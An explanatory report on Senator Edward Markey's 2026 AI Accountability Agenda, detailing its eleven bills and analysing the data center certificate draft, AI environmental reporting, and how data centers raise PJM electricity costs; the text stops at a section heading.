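# Senator Markey's AI Accountability Agenda: what its eleven bills would do and how far they have got

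## What is the AI Accountability Agenda?

The AI Accountability Agenda is a policy document on artificial intelligence that Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, released on 10 July 2026. It is subtitled "Taking Power Back from Big Tech" and gathers eleven bills on work, children, civil rights, health care, data centers and taxes. The United States has no general federal law on AI, and states have made most of the rules so far. Markey wants Congress to act as well.

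Senator Markey gave the story to the Guardian as an exclusive, according to The Next Web in *A US senator has a plan to make AI answer*. The same day, Senator Markey's office (2026) issued a press release from Boston with a link to a PDF of the *AI Accountability Agenda*. Each bill in the agenda has its own number and supporters, and can pass or die without the others. The Next Web described the contents as a package of bills, but there is no single package for Congress to vote on, as Biometric Update noted in *US lawmaker pushes AI safeguards for children and civil rights*.

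One of the eleven, the Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act, was not yet a bill. In the PDF, Markey's office lists it with the other legislation he "has proposed". The office calls it a discussion draft only in the press release, meaning text that a legislator publishes for comment before formally introducing it. Senator Markey's office (2026) released that text three days later, on 13 July. The *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts discussion draft* still has a blank where the act's short title should go. It also includes the stock line that Mr. Markey "introduced the following bill", though he had not yet done so.

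Markey has been writing rules for communications technology for three decades. He helped write the Telecommunications Act of 1996, as Saxena (2026) recounts in *Sen. Markey Now Has a 6-Part Agenda for AI Harms*, and with it the E-Rate program, which makes internet access cheaper for schools and libraries, especially in poorer areas. In 1998, while in the House, he co-wrote the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which generally covers children under 13. One of the eleven bills would update that law. He was still promoting the agenda on 1 December 2026, when he told a conference in Washington that the November midterm elections had been a referendum on AI and its data centers.

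### The argument for it

Markey argues mainly that Congress has no reason to wait and see how AI turns out, because it is already harming people. In the press release, he said public talk about AI has been about "the next breakthrough, the next headline, the next promise of the future", while people need answers to what is happening to them now. His examples are all of technology already in use: algorithms that help decide who gets a home or a loan, software that employers use to watch their staff, and chatbots that children turn to in a crisis. He also says that choosing between technical progress and basic protections for the public is a false choice. To support his case, he cites opinion polls that show widespread unease about AI.

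Markey's father lost a finger to a factory machine before modern safety laws existed, The Next Web reports, and the senator sees AI as the latest case of machines arriving well before the rules for them.

Because the agenda starts from present harms, none of its eleven bills deals with the dangers that more capable future systems might bring, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control, though these take up a good part of the wider debate on AI regulation. Markey does look ahead in places. In the chapter on work, he warns of the new power that AI gives employers over their workers and the possible loss of millions of jobs. The three bills in that chapter address employers' power but do little about job losses.

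All six chapters follow the same plan, under the labels "The Threat", "The Human Cost" and "The Solution": a general danger, then a person who has suffered from it, then one or more bills. The people are these:

- A 63-year-old delivery driver, an Army veteran, learned from an automated email that he had lost his job. When he appealed, he got more automated emails.
- A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot that had often been romantic with him.
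- A Massachusetts woman with 16 years of on-time rent payments could not rent a home because an algorithm had given her a low score.
- A cancer nurse in California drew blood from a patient after an AI system wrongly raised an alarm for sepsis. Hospital rules required her to act on the alarm, and she could have faced punishment if she had obtained an override and been wrong.
- A woman in rural Georgia lost the use of her well water after construction began on a nearby data center, and a Maryland man living on disability payments saw his energy bills rise by 80 percent in three years.

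The chapter on taxes has no real person in it, only types, such as a customer service worker who fears for her job.

Markey's office took these cases from news reports to show what kind of event each bill is meant to prevent. Each bill needs better evidence to support it, because the cases don't show how common such events are and some rest on one side's account. The Georgia developer denies responsibility for the water. The boy's mother has alleged that the chatbot exploited and groomed her son. The Massachusetts woman's lawsuit ended in a settlement, so there was no verdict on whether the algorithm discriminated.

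### The eleven bills

Only the data center draft was new when the agenda was announced. Markey had introduced the earliest of the other ten bills, the *Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act* (2025), known as COPPA 2.0, sixteen months before. The latest two, the *No Robot Bosses Act* (2026) and the *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026), were three weeks old. Some of the bills go back further than these dates suggest, because unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress and sponsors must reintroduce them. Representative Chris Deluzio first introduced the Stop Spying Bosses Act in the House in 2024, according to his office in *Deluzio, Bonamici Reintroduce Stop Spying Bosses Act*. Markey's bill on the environmental effects of AI also dates from 2024, according to Markey's office.

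The ten introduced bills went to several committees. Four went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions: the two just named, the *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2025) and the *Right to Override Act* (2025). The commerce committee received the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*. The *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2026* is with the committee on homeland security and governmental affairs, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* with environment and public works, and the Equal Tax Act with finance, according to the bill tracker LegiList (2026). Markey sits on the commerce and environment committees and is the top Democrat on a subcommittee of the health, education and labor committee, according to his office's *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act*. He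 does not sit on the finance committee, which he has to persuade on the tax bill.

The table gives the Senate number and date of each bill in the current Congress, the 119th, which runs from January 2025 to January 2027. Most have a companion, which is a matching bill in the House.

| Agenda heading | Bill | Senate number and date | Lead House sponsor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | No Robot Bosses Act | S. 4833, 18 June 2026 | Suzanne Bonamici (Democrat), H.R. 6371 | Stop employers from relying mainly on software to hire, fire or promote |
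| Workers | Stop Spying Bosses Act | S. 4831, 18 June 2026 | Chris Deluzio (Democrat), H.R. 9402 | Limit the data that employers collect on workers and ban its sale |
| Workers | Warehouse Worker Protection Act | S. 2613, 31 July 2025 | Donald Norcross (Democrat), H.R. 4896 | Ban dangerous speed quotas and make companies disclose quotas to workers |
| Children and teens | Youth AI Privacy Act | S. 4199, 25 March 2026 | None known | Set privacy and design rules for chatbots that minors use |
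| Children and teens | COPPA 2.0 | S. 836, 4 March 2025 | Tim Walberg (Republican), H.R. 6291, a separate House version | Extend the children's privacy law to teenagers and ban advertising targeted at minors |
| Civil rights | AI Civil Rights Act | S. 3308, 2 December 2025 | Yvette Clarke (Democrat), H.R. 6356 | Ban discriminatory algorithms in decisions on jobs, housing, credit and the like |
| Civil rights | Eliminating BIAS Act | S. 3680, 15 January 2026 | Summer Lee (Democrat), H.R. 7110 | Put a civil rights office in every federal agency that uses, funds or oversees AI |
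| Health care | Right to Override Act | S. 2997, 9 October 2025 | None known | Let health workers overrule an AI system without punishment |
| Data centers | AI Environmental Impacts Act | S. 4727, 9 June 2026 | Don Beyer (Democrat), H.R. 9183 | Make companies report the energy use and environmental effects of AI data centers |
| Data centers | Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act | No number; draft text of 13 July 2026 | None | Require a federal certificate before construction of a data center |
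| AI wealth | Equal Tax Act | S. 4122, 17 March 2026 | Delia Ramirez (Democrat), H.R. 5336 | Tax investment income like wages for people who make more than $1 million |

The last column is based on summaries from Markey's office, which can be broader than the text of the bills. For example, the office says the AI Civil Rights Act would require independently audited assessments of an algorithm before its release. But Biometric Update points out that the bill would require a company to use an independent auditor only if the company's own preliminary evaluation found harm plausible.

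### How a bill becomes law

Congress has two chambers, the Senate with 100 members and the House of Representatives with 435. A member introduces a bill in one chamber, which then refers it to a committee, and most bills get no further. Congress Docket's page on the *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025) lists seven steps and shows two as complete for the House version, introduction and referral, both on 3 December 2025.

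If the committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides to take up a bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. At a markup on 5 August 2026, the Senate commerce committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act with a substitute amendment, according to FastDemocracy's page on the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). A substitute replaces the whole text of a bill, so the approved version differs from the one Markey wrote in March.

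The next step is the floor, meaning debate and a vote in the full chamber. In the Senate, opponents can usually hold a bill up unless 60 senators vote to end the debate. A bill can avoid this through unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the chamber to pass it and it passes without a recorded vote if nobody present objects. The Senate passed COPPA 2.0 this way on 5 March 2026. That is an achievement for a technology bill, though it shows only that no senator chose to block it, not that all 100 actively supported it.

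The other chamber must then pass exactly the same text. The House instead passed its own version of COPPA 2.0 on 29 June 2026, inside a larger bill called the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, as Congressman Walberg's office announced in *House Passes Walberg and Lee's Legislation to Protect Children's Online Privacy* (2026). Until the two chambers agree on one text, neither version can go to the president, who signs a bill into law or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

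### Who would enforce the bills

Who should enforce a law is often disputed in the United States. Congress can leave enforcement to a federal agency and to the attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states. It can also add a private right of action, which lets people sue a company that has harmed them. Supporters of such clauses do not trust agencies to have the staff or the will to pursue every case, while businesses fear a flood of lawsuits. Markey's AI Civil Rights Act would let private individuals sue, as GBH reported in *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025), while his Youth AI Privacy Act, as introduced, would let only a parent or legal guardian do so.

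Congress can preempt state laws, meaning that it overrides them with federal law, even if it puts little in their place. Markey opposes this for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, through an amendment he led with Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Marsha Blackburn, according to his office's *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order*. He also says that a patchwork of state laws would leave too many people exposed. The two positions are compatible if federal law sets a minimum and states may go beyond it.

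The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles consumer protection and competition, and several of the bills would have it both write and enforce the detailed rules. The Youth AI Privacy Act, for instance, would have the FTC decide how long a chatbot may keep using what a child has told it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power markets, while state regulators oversee most of what households pay. Markey urged FERC in a November 2025 letter to protect households from unjust rate increases as data centers use more power.

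The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks. Markey's draft would also make it review data centers. Before a company could build one, the FCC would have to certify that the site "will not harm the public interest", after weighing its effects on air, water, noise, energy costs and local wildlife.

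## What would a data center have to prove and report?

Markey's two data center bills would apply only to data centers above 50 megawatts, roughly the average power use of 40,000 American homes. The Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act would require a company to get a certificate from the FCC before building one. The AI Environmental Impacts Act would require the company to report every year on the data center's energy use, water use and pollution.

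In July 2026 The Next Web expected Markey to introduce the certificate plan as a bill within weeks, but he does not appear to have done so by early December.

A search of Congress's records for the name turns up a different bill, H.R. 9629, the *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act of 2026* (2026). Greg Landsman, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, introduced it on 9 July, the day before Markey released his agenda. Landsman's bill, which includes no certificate, would make the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to study noise, air pollution, water use, carbon emissions and waste, with best practices to follow, according to his office's *Landsman Introduced Third AI Data Center Bill in Congress* (2026).

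### Which data centers need a certificate

Title I of Markey's discussion draft covers facilities that mainly hold equipment for hosting information systems, control their own indoor climate, and have an energy demand above 50 megawatts. The definition does not mention AI, so a large site for ordinary cloud storage would need a certificate too. It also does not specify whether the 50 megawatts is peak or average demand. The AI Environmental Impacts Act is clearer, since it measures a site by its maximum rated capacity or its peak load.

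Facilities with the same owner in the same utility area count as one, so a company couldn't have a 90-megawatt campus counted as two 45-megawatt facilities just by splitting it. But it might be able to do so by putting each half in a different subsidiary's name. That is a real risk if data centers "frequently obscure their ownership structures", as Senator Markey's office says in the agenda.

Markey seems to have anticipated this, because his bill would let the FCC add its own criteria, "including anticircumvention provisions". But as worded, a facility counts as a data center only if it meets the FCC's criteria as well as all the others. Extra criteria can only narrow the definition, so the FCC could not use them to catch a company that had avoided it. This looks like a drafting error that would be easy to fix.

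### How the FCC would decide

Before construction, the FCC would have to evaluate the data center's potential effects on nine things:

1. Air quality, including emissions upstream and downstream of the site
2. Water quality, including toxic pollutants, temperature, cloudiness and nutrients
3. The availability and cost of water, both locally and across the watershed
4. Average noise and light levels around the site
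5. Energy costs and the reliability of the electricity system
6. The local ecosystem and wildlife
7. The local economy, including the subsidies and tax breaks on offer
8. Community well-being, including any agreement in which the developer promises local benefits
9. Jobs, particularly full-time jobs that pay at least the prevailing local wage

The FCC would have to consult the EPA, the Department of Energy and FERC. It would also have to consult state, local and tribal environmental agencies, zoning boards, permitting authorities, economic development agencies and consumer advocates, as well as state utility commissions and the organizations that run the regional grid. It would not have to follow their advice. Residents have no guaranteed say of their own at this stage, because the draft provides for public comment only in the later reviews.

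If the FCC then determines that the data center will not harm the public interest, it must issue the certificate. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on the company, because if the evidence is inconclusive, the FCC cannot make that finding and the company cannot build.

Markey's draft does not specify how the FCC should combine the nine factors into one decision. The FCC might weigh benefits against harms, so that new jobs could make up for a strained water supply, or it might refuse a certificate for serious harm on any one factor. The first reading seems more natural, since the list includes jobs and the local economy, and a data center will usually do well on them, at least during construction. The choice matters a great deal for a project like Meta's $800 million data center in Cheyenne, Wyoming. Meta projected more than 1,000 construction jobs at the peak and 100 permanent ones,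 according to Fortune (2026), and city officials now hold the site responsible for contaminating Cheyenne's water reuse system. Had the FCC expected both the jobs and the contamination, the draft would have left it unclear whether to grant a certificate.

Every two years after issuing a certificate, the FCC would have to repeat the evaluation and take public comments. If a data center no longer passed, the FCC could impose fines in proportion to how long and how badly it had fallen short, or seek other remedies. The fines have no fixed amount or cap. Because "compliance" means passing the same nine-part evaluation again, a company could also fail through no fault of its own. For example, a drought or a second data center next door could change the result for water even if the first one ran as before. Title I has no specific penalty for a company that builds without a certificate.

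The certificate would come on top of state and local rules. The bill's savings clause would keep every state or local regulation on building and running data centers in force, so a county could still reject a project that the FCC had approved.

### Where are the minimum standards?

Title I of the draft sets no minimum standards for a data center's impacts, although Senator Markey's office, when it published the draft, described the certificate as proof that a data center "will meet minimum standards for energy, environmental, and economic impacts". The title has no numerical limits on water use, noise or pollutants, and it does not require the FCC to write any. It has a bracketed X in place of the distance for measuring noise and light, and it sets no deadline for the FCC's decision. The draft requires the certificate only before construction, while the office described it as a step before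 permitting as well.

Title II, which deals with electricity, has firmer duties, but the FCC's certificate does not depend on them.

Some of this is normal for a discussion draft, and the bracketed X is plainly a placeholder. There is also a good argument against national limits. Using half a million gallons of water a day matters little beside a large river but is serious in a dry county, so a single limit would be too strict in one place and too lax in the other. Still, a minimum standard is a requirement that every project must meet, and a list of things to consider does not set one. As the text stands, neither a company nor its neighbors could tell in advance whether its plans would pass.

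### Why the FCC?

Neither the draft nor the press releases from Markey's office explain why he chose the FCC. He may have chosen it partly because he sits on the Senate committee that oversees it and has written laws for it to carry out since the 1990s. The FCC also has long experience with public interest tests, which it uses when it grants broadcast licenses. And the draft defines a data center partly by whether people in other states use what is stored there, which is close to the FCC's usual work on interstate communications. But these are guesses, and little on the list of nine has anything to do with communications.

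The closest existing model is FERC's certificate of "public convenience and necessity", which the Natural Gas Act requires a company to obtain before building an interstate gas pipeline. The company has to show that the public needs the pipeline. FERC reviews the environmental effects, weighs the harm against the public benefit and can attach conditions to its approval. Markey's certificate would require less in one respect, since a data center company would have to show only that its project does no harm, not that the public needs it.

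A data center certificate would also give the company much less than a pipeline certificate does. The holder of a pipeline certificate can take private land by eminent domain, with compensation, and can override many conflicting state and local rules, though states keep some powers under federal environmental law. The holder of a data center certificate could do neither and would still need every other permission the project requires.

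One objection to giving the FCC this job is that it lacks the expertise. Its staff know about spectrum and networks, but they would have to judge questions about aquifers (the underground layers that hold well water), wildlife and electricians' wages. The required consultation partly answers this, since the EPA could supply the science on water and FERC the figures on electricity. No other agency covers all nine subjects either. Markey wants a national framework that can "tackle all of these issues together", which is a decent argument for having one agency decide but doesn't explain why it should be the FCC. The EPA already works on the first four subjects and the sixth, and Markey gives it all the other work in Title I.

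Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997, wants an expert agency for AI but warns that the Supreme Court has undermined such bodies. He made this argument in *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act* (Hundt, 2026) on 1 July 2026, before Markey's draft came out. In the Slaughter case, the Court let the president dismiss any member of a multimember agency, and Hundt expects this to make commissions more partisan. He adds that courts defer less to agencies' decisions than they used to. With no numbers in the law, the meaning of "the public interest" for Markey's certificate could depend on whether the president wants data centers built fast or stopped. Companies and residents who disliked the result would have many grounds to challenge it in court.

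The other likely complaint is delay, because a company would face a long consultation with no deadline and then the state and local process. Congress, by contrast, has recently moved to speed up permitting. In November 2026 the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill to speed up reviews of energy projects and make data centers pay for their energy costs, as the Associated Press reported in *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026). By 4 December President Trump had signed a bill to speed up permits for energy and broadband projects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Broadband and AI Videos Coming Online* (2026).

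A supporter of the certificate could answer that data centers already face long delays because many communities don't want them. Data Center Watch, a pressure group, counted $64 billion in projects that opponents had delayed or blocked, as the BBC reported in *'I can't drink the water'*. More than 50 cities have enacted bans or moratoria on new data centers, according to Fortune (2026). If people trusted a federal review, some might drop their opposition. The industry might reply that this is unlikely to achieve much while every local ban stays in force.

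Hundt instead proposes a national auction in which the government would match developers with communities. Towns that wanted a data center would bid by offering land, zoning and infrastructure, and would get benefits in return, above all new cheap clean power. The auction would give developers the certainty that Markey's certificate lacks, but it relies on towns to strike a good bargain and does little for people who live just outside them. Markey could address part of the complaint about delay much more simply by giving the FCC a deadline.

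### The grants

The rest of Title I is about money. The EPA would have $850 million a year to hand out from fiscal year 2027 to fiscal year 2031:

| Purpose | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Finding, monitoring and responding to harm from air pollution | 50 |
| Further air quality grants under the Clean Air Act | 50 |
| Water quality monitoring and pollution control | 100 |
| Technical help with water quality | 30 |
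| Local noise programs | 20 |
| Grants to partnerships of governments and community groups | 560 |
| Technical help for those partnerships | 40 |
| **Total** | **850** |

That makes $4.25 billion over five years. These sums are authorizations, which set what Congress may spend. Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending laws.

About 70 percent of the total is for the partnerships. Each would join a state, tribal or local government with a community nonprofit, for work that benefits disadvantaged communities. They could use the money to measure and clean up pollution, pay for inspectors and permit staff, or help residents take part in zoning decisions. The partnerships may be the most useful part of Title I, since a small county often has few people who can check an application from one of the world's largest companies. The money would come from taxpayers, however,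 because Title I charges developers no fee. It also authorizes no money for the FCC, which would have to review all the certificates.

### What companies would report each year

The AI Environmental Impacts Act is a milder measure that would not stop anyone from building and covers only data centers that run AI. In the text Congress has published, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, would convene a group from industry, universities, civil society, local governments and tribes to work out how to measure the effects of AI. The EPA would draw on that work to write the reporting requirements, after taking public comments on a draft. Every company that operates an AI data center above 50 megawatts would then report to the EPA each year.

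The reports would cover:

- energy, including how much power comes from the grid, from generators on the site and from backup systems, and the carbon emissions per computing task
- water use
- local air and water pollution
- electronic waste
- local noise and light

The EPA would need enough detail to check the figures, and it would publish them on a website.

Markey has changed how much he asks of companies since 2024. His first version, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024* (2024), relied on companies to report voluntarily.

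| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any developer or operator of an AI system that chooses to | Every operator of an AI data center above 50 megawatts |
| To whom | NIST | EPA |
| How often | Not specified | Every year |
| Penalty | None | A possible fine when a report is more than six months overdue |
| Deadline for a federal study of AI's effects | Two years after the law passes | One year after the law passes |

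The 2026 version is narrower in one way. A company that develops AI in somebody else's data center could have reported under the 2024 system, but the new version would require only the data center's operator to report.

In a statement of support that Senator Markey's office published with the bill, Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen said that communities can't assess a proposed data center when "developers lock all the detail behind non-disclosures". His point is strong, but the bill would only partly solve the problem. The EPA would have to withhold whatever falls under the trade secrets exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which also protects confidential commercial information, and companies would probably claim that exemption for their power and water figures. The reports would also come only from data centers already in operation, so a town considering a new one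 could use them only to see what happened elsewhere.

The fines are weak. If a company breaks the reporting rules, the EPA must seek corrective action, but it can impose a fine only if no report has arrived six months after the due date. The amount depends on the size of the facilities and the length of the delay. A company that files a thin or careless report on time risks no fine under this bill. The bill also sets no deadline for the EPA to write the requirements, so an administration that disliked the law could put off the first reports for years.

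### How strong is the evidence of local harm?

**Water.** The Georgia woman in the agenda is Beverly Morris, who lives about 400 yards from a Meta data center in Mansfield. She told the BBC that its construction had filled her private well with sediment. She, her husband and three other families have since sued Meta and the local development authority. They allege that clearing, blasting and excavation disturbed the aquifer and sent silt into their wells. A reporter from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) saw jars of brown water that the couple had flushed from their filter.

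Meta calls the lawsuit baseless. Its study found that groundwater flows away from the families' land, the newspaper reports. That would count heavily in Meta's favor if it held up, but Meta chose and paid for the study. Meta also says all the water for building and running the site came from a local utility. This doesn't address the main complaint, which is that construction stirred up sediment, not that Meta pumped the wells dry. The company has become more certain with time. In a June 2025 letter to the Morrises, it described a review that found the data center was likely not the cause. By May 2026 it was telling Fortune that its study had "confirmed there is no connection".

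The government has not settled the matter. At a hearing in May 2026, the head of the EPA's water office promised to look into complaints about water near the site, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA to Investigate Meta Data Center Link to Contaminated Water* (2026). The EPA later wrote that neither it nor the state regulates private wells, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports. The water is bad and the timing is suspicious, but the cause remains disputed. Samples from the wells before the blasting began would have helped a great deal. The FCC's evaluation under Markey's draft would include the cloudiness of water, but the draft does not require testing nearby private wells first.

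The Cheyenne case is better evidence that a data center can pollute water, because city officials made the accusation. But the accusation concerns the water reuse system, so The Next Web was imprecise when it wrote that a data center had contaminated "a city's water".

The effect on water supplies is easier to measure. Meta's Georgia site uses about 10 percent of Newton County's daily water, according to the head of the county's water authority, cited by PPC Land. A data center of that kind typically uses around 500,000 gallons a day, the NZ Herald reports, and local water rates were due to rise by 33 percent in two years, compared with the usual 2 percent a year. Other data center companies have also been asking the county for water, so Meta is not the only cause. The county expects a water deficit by 2030, which gives it good reason to want these numbers before it approves the next project.

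Data centers use a small share of the country's water. They directly consumed 17.4 billion gallons in 2023, and the EPA expects them to consume between 38 and 73 billion in 2028, according to Fortune. The United States withdraws around 300 billion gallons a day from its rivers, lakes and aquifers for all purposes, so even the higher forecast for the whole year is about a quarter of one day's withdrawals. Any harm is local, which supports Markey's decision to have each site judged separately.

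The national figures are also hard to compare. The Houston Advanced Research Center, also cited by Fortune, estimated that data centers in Texas alone would use 49 billion gallons in 2025, nearly three times the national figure for 2023. The Texas estimate presumably includes water that power plants use to make the data centers' electricity, while the national one counts only what the data centers consume themselves, since growth can't explain the difference. Standard reports to the EPA would clear up this kind of confusion, which is probably the best argument for the AI Environmental Impacts Act.

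**Air.** Data centers pollute the air mainly through their power supply, especially on-site gas turbines and diesel backup generators. How much of this pollution nearby residents breathe depends on the equipment, how often it runs and the weather, so a national average would be of little use for judging any one place. The Georgia families complain of dust storms and chemical emissions, but so far these are only allegations in a lawsuit.

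Environmentalists argue that the bipartisan permitting bill will make it easier to build gas-powered data centers (Chow, 2026, *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway' to the AI Data Center*). The EPA has also been loosening its own rules. In September 2025, according to Senator Markey's office, he objected to the agency's decision to let large polluters, including data centers, begin some early work without an air permit. His certificate would add a second federal check on air pollution as the EPA's own check weakens.

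**Noise.** Cooling fans and generators can run day and night, and the Georgia families complain of both noise and bright light. In its 2025 letter, Meta apologized to the Morrises and listed steps to dim and screen the light. It is much less clear whether data center noise makes people ill, and Markey treats the question as open. His discussion draft would give the EPA two years to study how officials should measure the noise, at what level it begins to affect health and which methods reduce it. The FCC would have to start judging noise as soon as the first application came in, without waiting for the EPA's findings.

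## Who would pay for the electricity that data centers use?

A data center can affect electricity prices for households several states away. Title II of Markey's discussion draft would require FERC to write rules to address this. Companies would have to pay for the power plants and lines they need and use less electricity when supply is short. They would also have to match their whole peak demand with new renewable energy or payments into a federal fund.

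### How a data center can raise other people's bills

Most of the evidence comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and the wholesale power market for about 66 million people in Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM pays power plants to be available, on top of what they earn by selling electricity. It sets these payments through a capacity auction, normally held three years ahead. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity to cover both. Every plant whose offer is accepted gets the price of the last accepted offer.

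A small rise in demand can therefore be very expensive. Suppose ten plants offer 100 megawatts each, nine of them at $50 per megawatt per day and the tenth at $300. A region that needs 900 megawatts pays $45,000 a day. If a data center raises demand to 1,000 megawatts, all ten plants get $300 per megawatt and the region pays $300,000 a day. The data center, with a tenth of the demand, pays about $30,000 of that. Everyone else pays $270,000 for the same 900 megawatts.

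The real market has behaved much like this. In PJM's capacity auction for the year from June 2026, data centers raised total charges by 82 percent, but the capacity PJM bought rose by only 0.7 percent, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator.

High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, which would bring prices down again. But new gas projects in PJM have taken an average of 7.4 years to go from application to connection agreement, according to a study that Lahvis and colleagues cite, and gas turbine makers have long backlogs. PJM missed its reserve target in each of its last two auctions, so customers have been paying much more while getting less reserve than planned.

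Data centers may also need new lines and substations. Utilities usually recover the cost of these from all their customers over decades, and PJM spreads the cost of some large lines across several states. Bisnow cites an estimate that customers in West Virginia may have to pay $440 million for a line that supplies data centers in Virginia and brings them no power. If a company cancels its project after the utility has built a line for it, the other customers still have to pay for the line.

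More demand can also lower bills. Poles, wires and power plants cost about the same no matter how much people use them. If a utility spreads $1 billion of fixed costs over 10 million megawatt-hours a year, customers pay $100 per megawatt-hour toward them. A 200-megawatt data center that adds 1.5 million megawatt-hours brings this down to $87, if the utility doesn't have to build anything for it.

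Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found this pattern across the country. Between 2019 and 2024, average electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where demand grew fastest. This is good evidence that growth need not raise bills, but large users pay lower rates than households, so the average can fall just because a state has gained large users. The data also end before June 2025, when PJM's capacity prices jumped.

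### Where the $9.3 billion comes from

Senator Markey's office writes in the agenda that data centers added an estimated $9.3 billion to customers' costs in the PJM region in 2025. It cites *Projected data center growth spurs PJM capacity prices by factor of 10* (Kunkel, 2025), which takes the figure from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

The monitor recalculated the capacity auction for the year from June 2025 without demand from data centers, both those already running and those in PJM's forecast. The charges came to about $5.4 billion instead of $14.7 billion. The $9.3 billion difference therefore covers June 2025 to May 2026 rather than calendar 2025. Kunkel also describes it as 63 percent of the increase in prices, but it is 63 percent of the total charges.

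The $9.3 billion estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes that power plants would have made the same offers without data centers, but some old plants might have closed if prices had stayed low, which would make the estimate too high. It also leaves out whatever data centers added to the price of electricity itself and to the cost of transmission. I don't think either problem threatens the basic finding, because the monitor has now repeated the exercise for three more auctions, with the results below. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the four-year total at $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of all capacity charges.

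| Year from June | Price per megawatt per day | Total charges | Due to data centers | Data center demand in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) | 7,927 MW |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) | 11,993 MW |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) | 17,071 MW |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) | 21,470 MW |

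Data centers' demand nearly triples, but the amount attributable to them falls, mainly because PJM has capped the price since the second of these auctions. Without the cap, data centers would have raised the charges for the year starting in June 2026 by 278 percent instead of 82 percent, according to Lahvis and colleagues.

Much of this money is for data centers that had not been built at the time of the auction. They account for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for the year from June 2027, Utility Dive reports. Developers often ask several utilities for power for a single project, and RTO Insider cites a former Google senior director who said there could be five to ten times more requests than data centers. In summer 2025, demand from large users was 12 to 14 percent above forecast in the Virginia and northern Illinois zones, but in three other zones the forecast demand did not appear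 at all.

PJM planned a one-time extra auction to make up a shortfall of about 6,800 megawatts, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). PJM now wants to open bidding on 1 March 2027 (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026, *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart*). By November, utilities had cut their demand forecasts so far that PJM might need to buy only 630 megawatts, according to analysts (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). That month the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay its next regular auction, due in December, until it had taken data centers out of the forecast. They warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

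The effect on household bills is noticeable but smaller than one might expect from the billions of dollars involved. Kunkel reports that the average bill in Washington, DC, rose by $21 a month in June 2025, and that capacity prices caused about $10 of the increase. In the first half of 2026, a megawatt-hour cost $114.50 on PJM's wholesale market. Data centers accounted for $11.11 of that, counting only their effect on capacity charges. The total was $38 higher than a year earlier, and about $23 of the increase came from the price of electricity itself, which spiked in January.

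The agenda mentions a Maryland man whose energy bills rose by 80 percent in three years. The jump in capacity prices can explain only the last few months of that increase, because it reached customers in June 2025 and the article that Markey's office cites about him came out that September.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, instead blame the way PJM models supply and demand, and estimate that its modeling errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on data centers and power. Both explanations can be partly right, because data centers have tightened supply, and errors in PJM's model cost more when supply is tight.

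### What Title II would require

Within a year of the law's passage, FERC would have to order every grid region to set up a separate queue for data centers that want to connect. A company in the queue would have to:

- pay a fee to join, and another if it decided to leave
- pay the full cost of any new or upgraded infrastructure, including power plants, that the data center needs "directly or indirectly"
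- sign a binding agreement to cut or shift its electricity use when the utility or grid operator asks, at peak times or when the grid is under stress
- use project labor agreements, which settle pay and conditions with unions before construction begins, and labor peace agreements, under which an employer stays neutral if its workers want to form a union
- meet the renewable energy requirement

The fees should discourage companies from holding places in several queues for one project, which would make the forecasts more reliable. How well this works depends on the size of the fees, which FERC would set under the draft, along with the fines for breaking the rules. The labor agreements are largely unrelated to electricity bills.

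Title II would extend FERC's role into areas that states mostly regulate, including power plants. It opens by declaring that data centers' heavy use of electricity is interstate commerce, presumably to support the federal role. States would also have to consider similar rules of their own and decide within a year, but they could reject them.

### An example: a 200-megawatt data center

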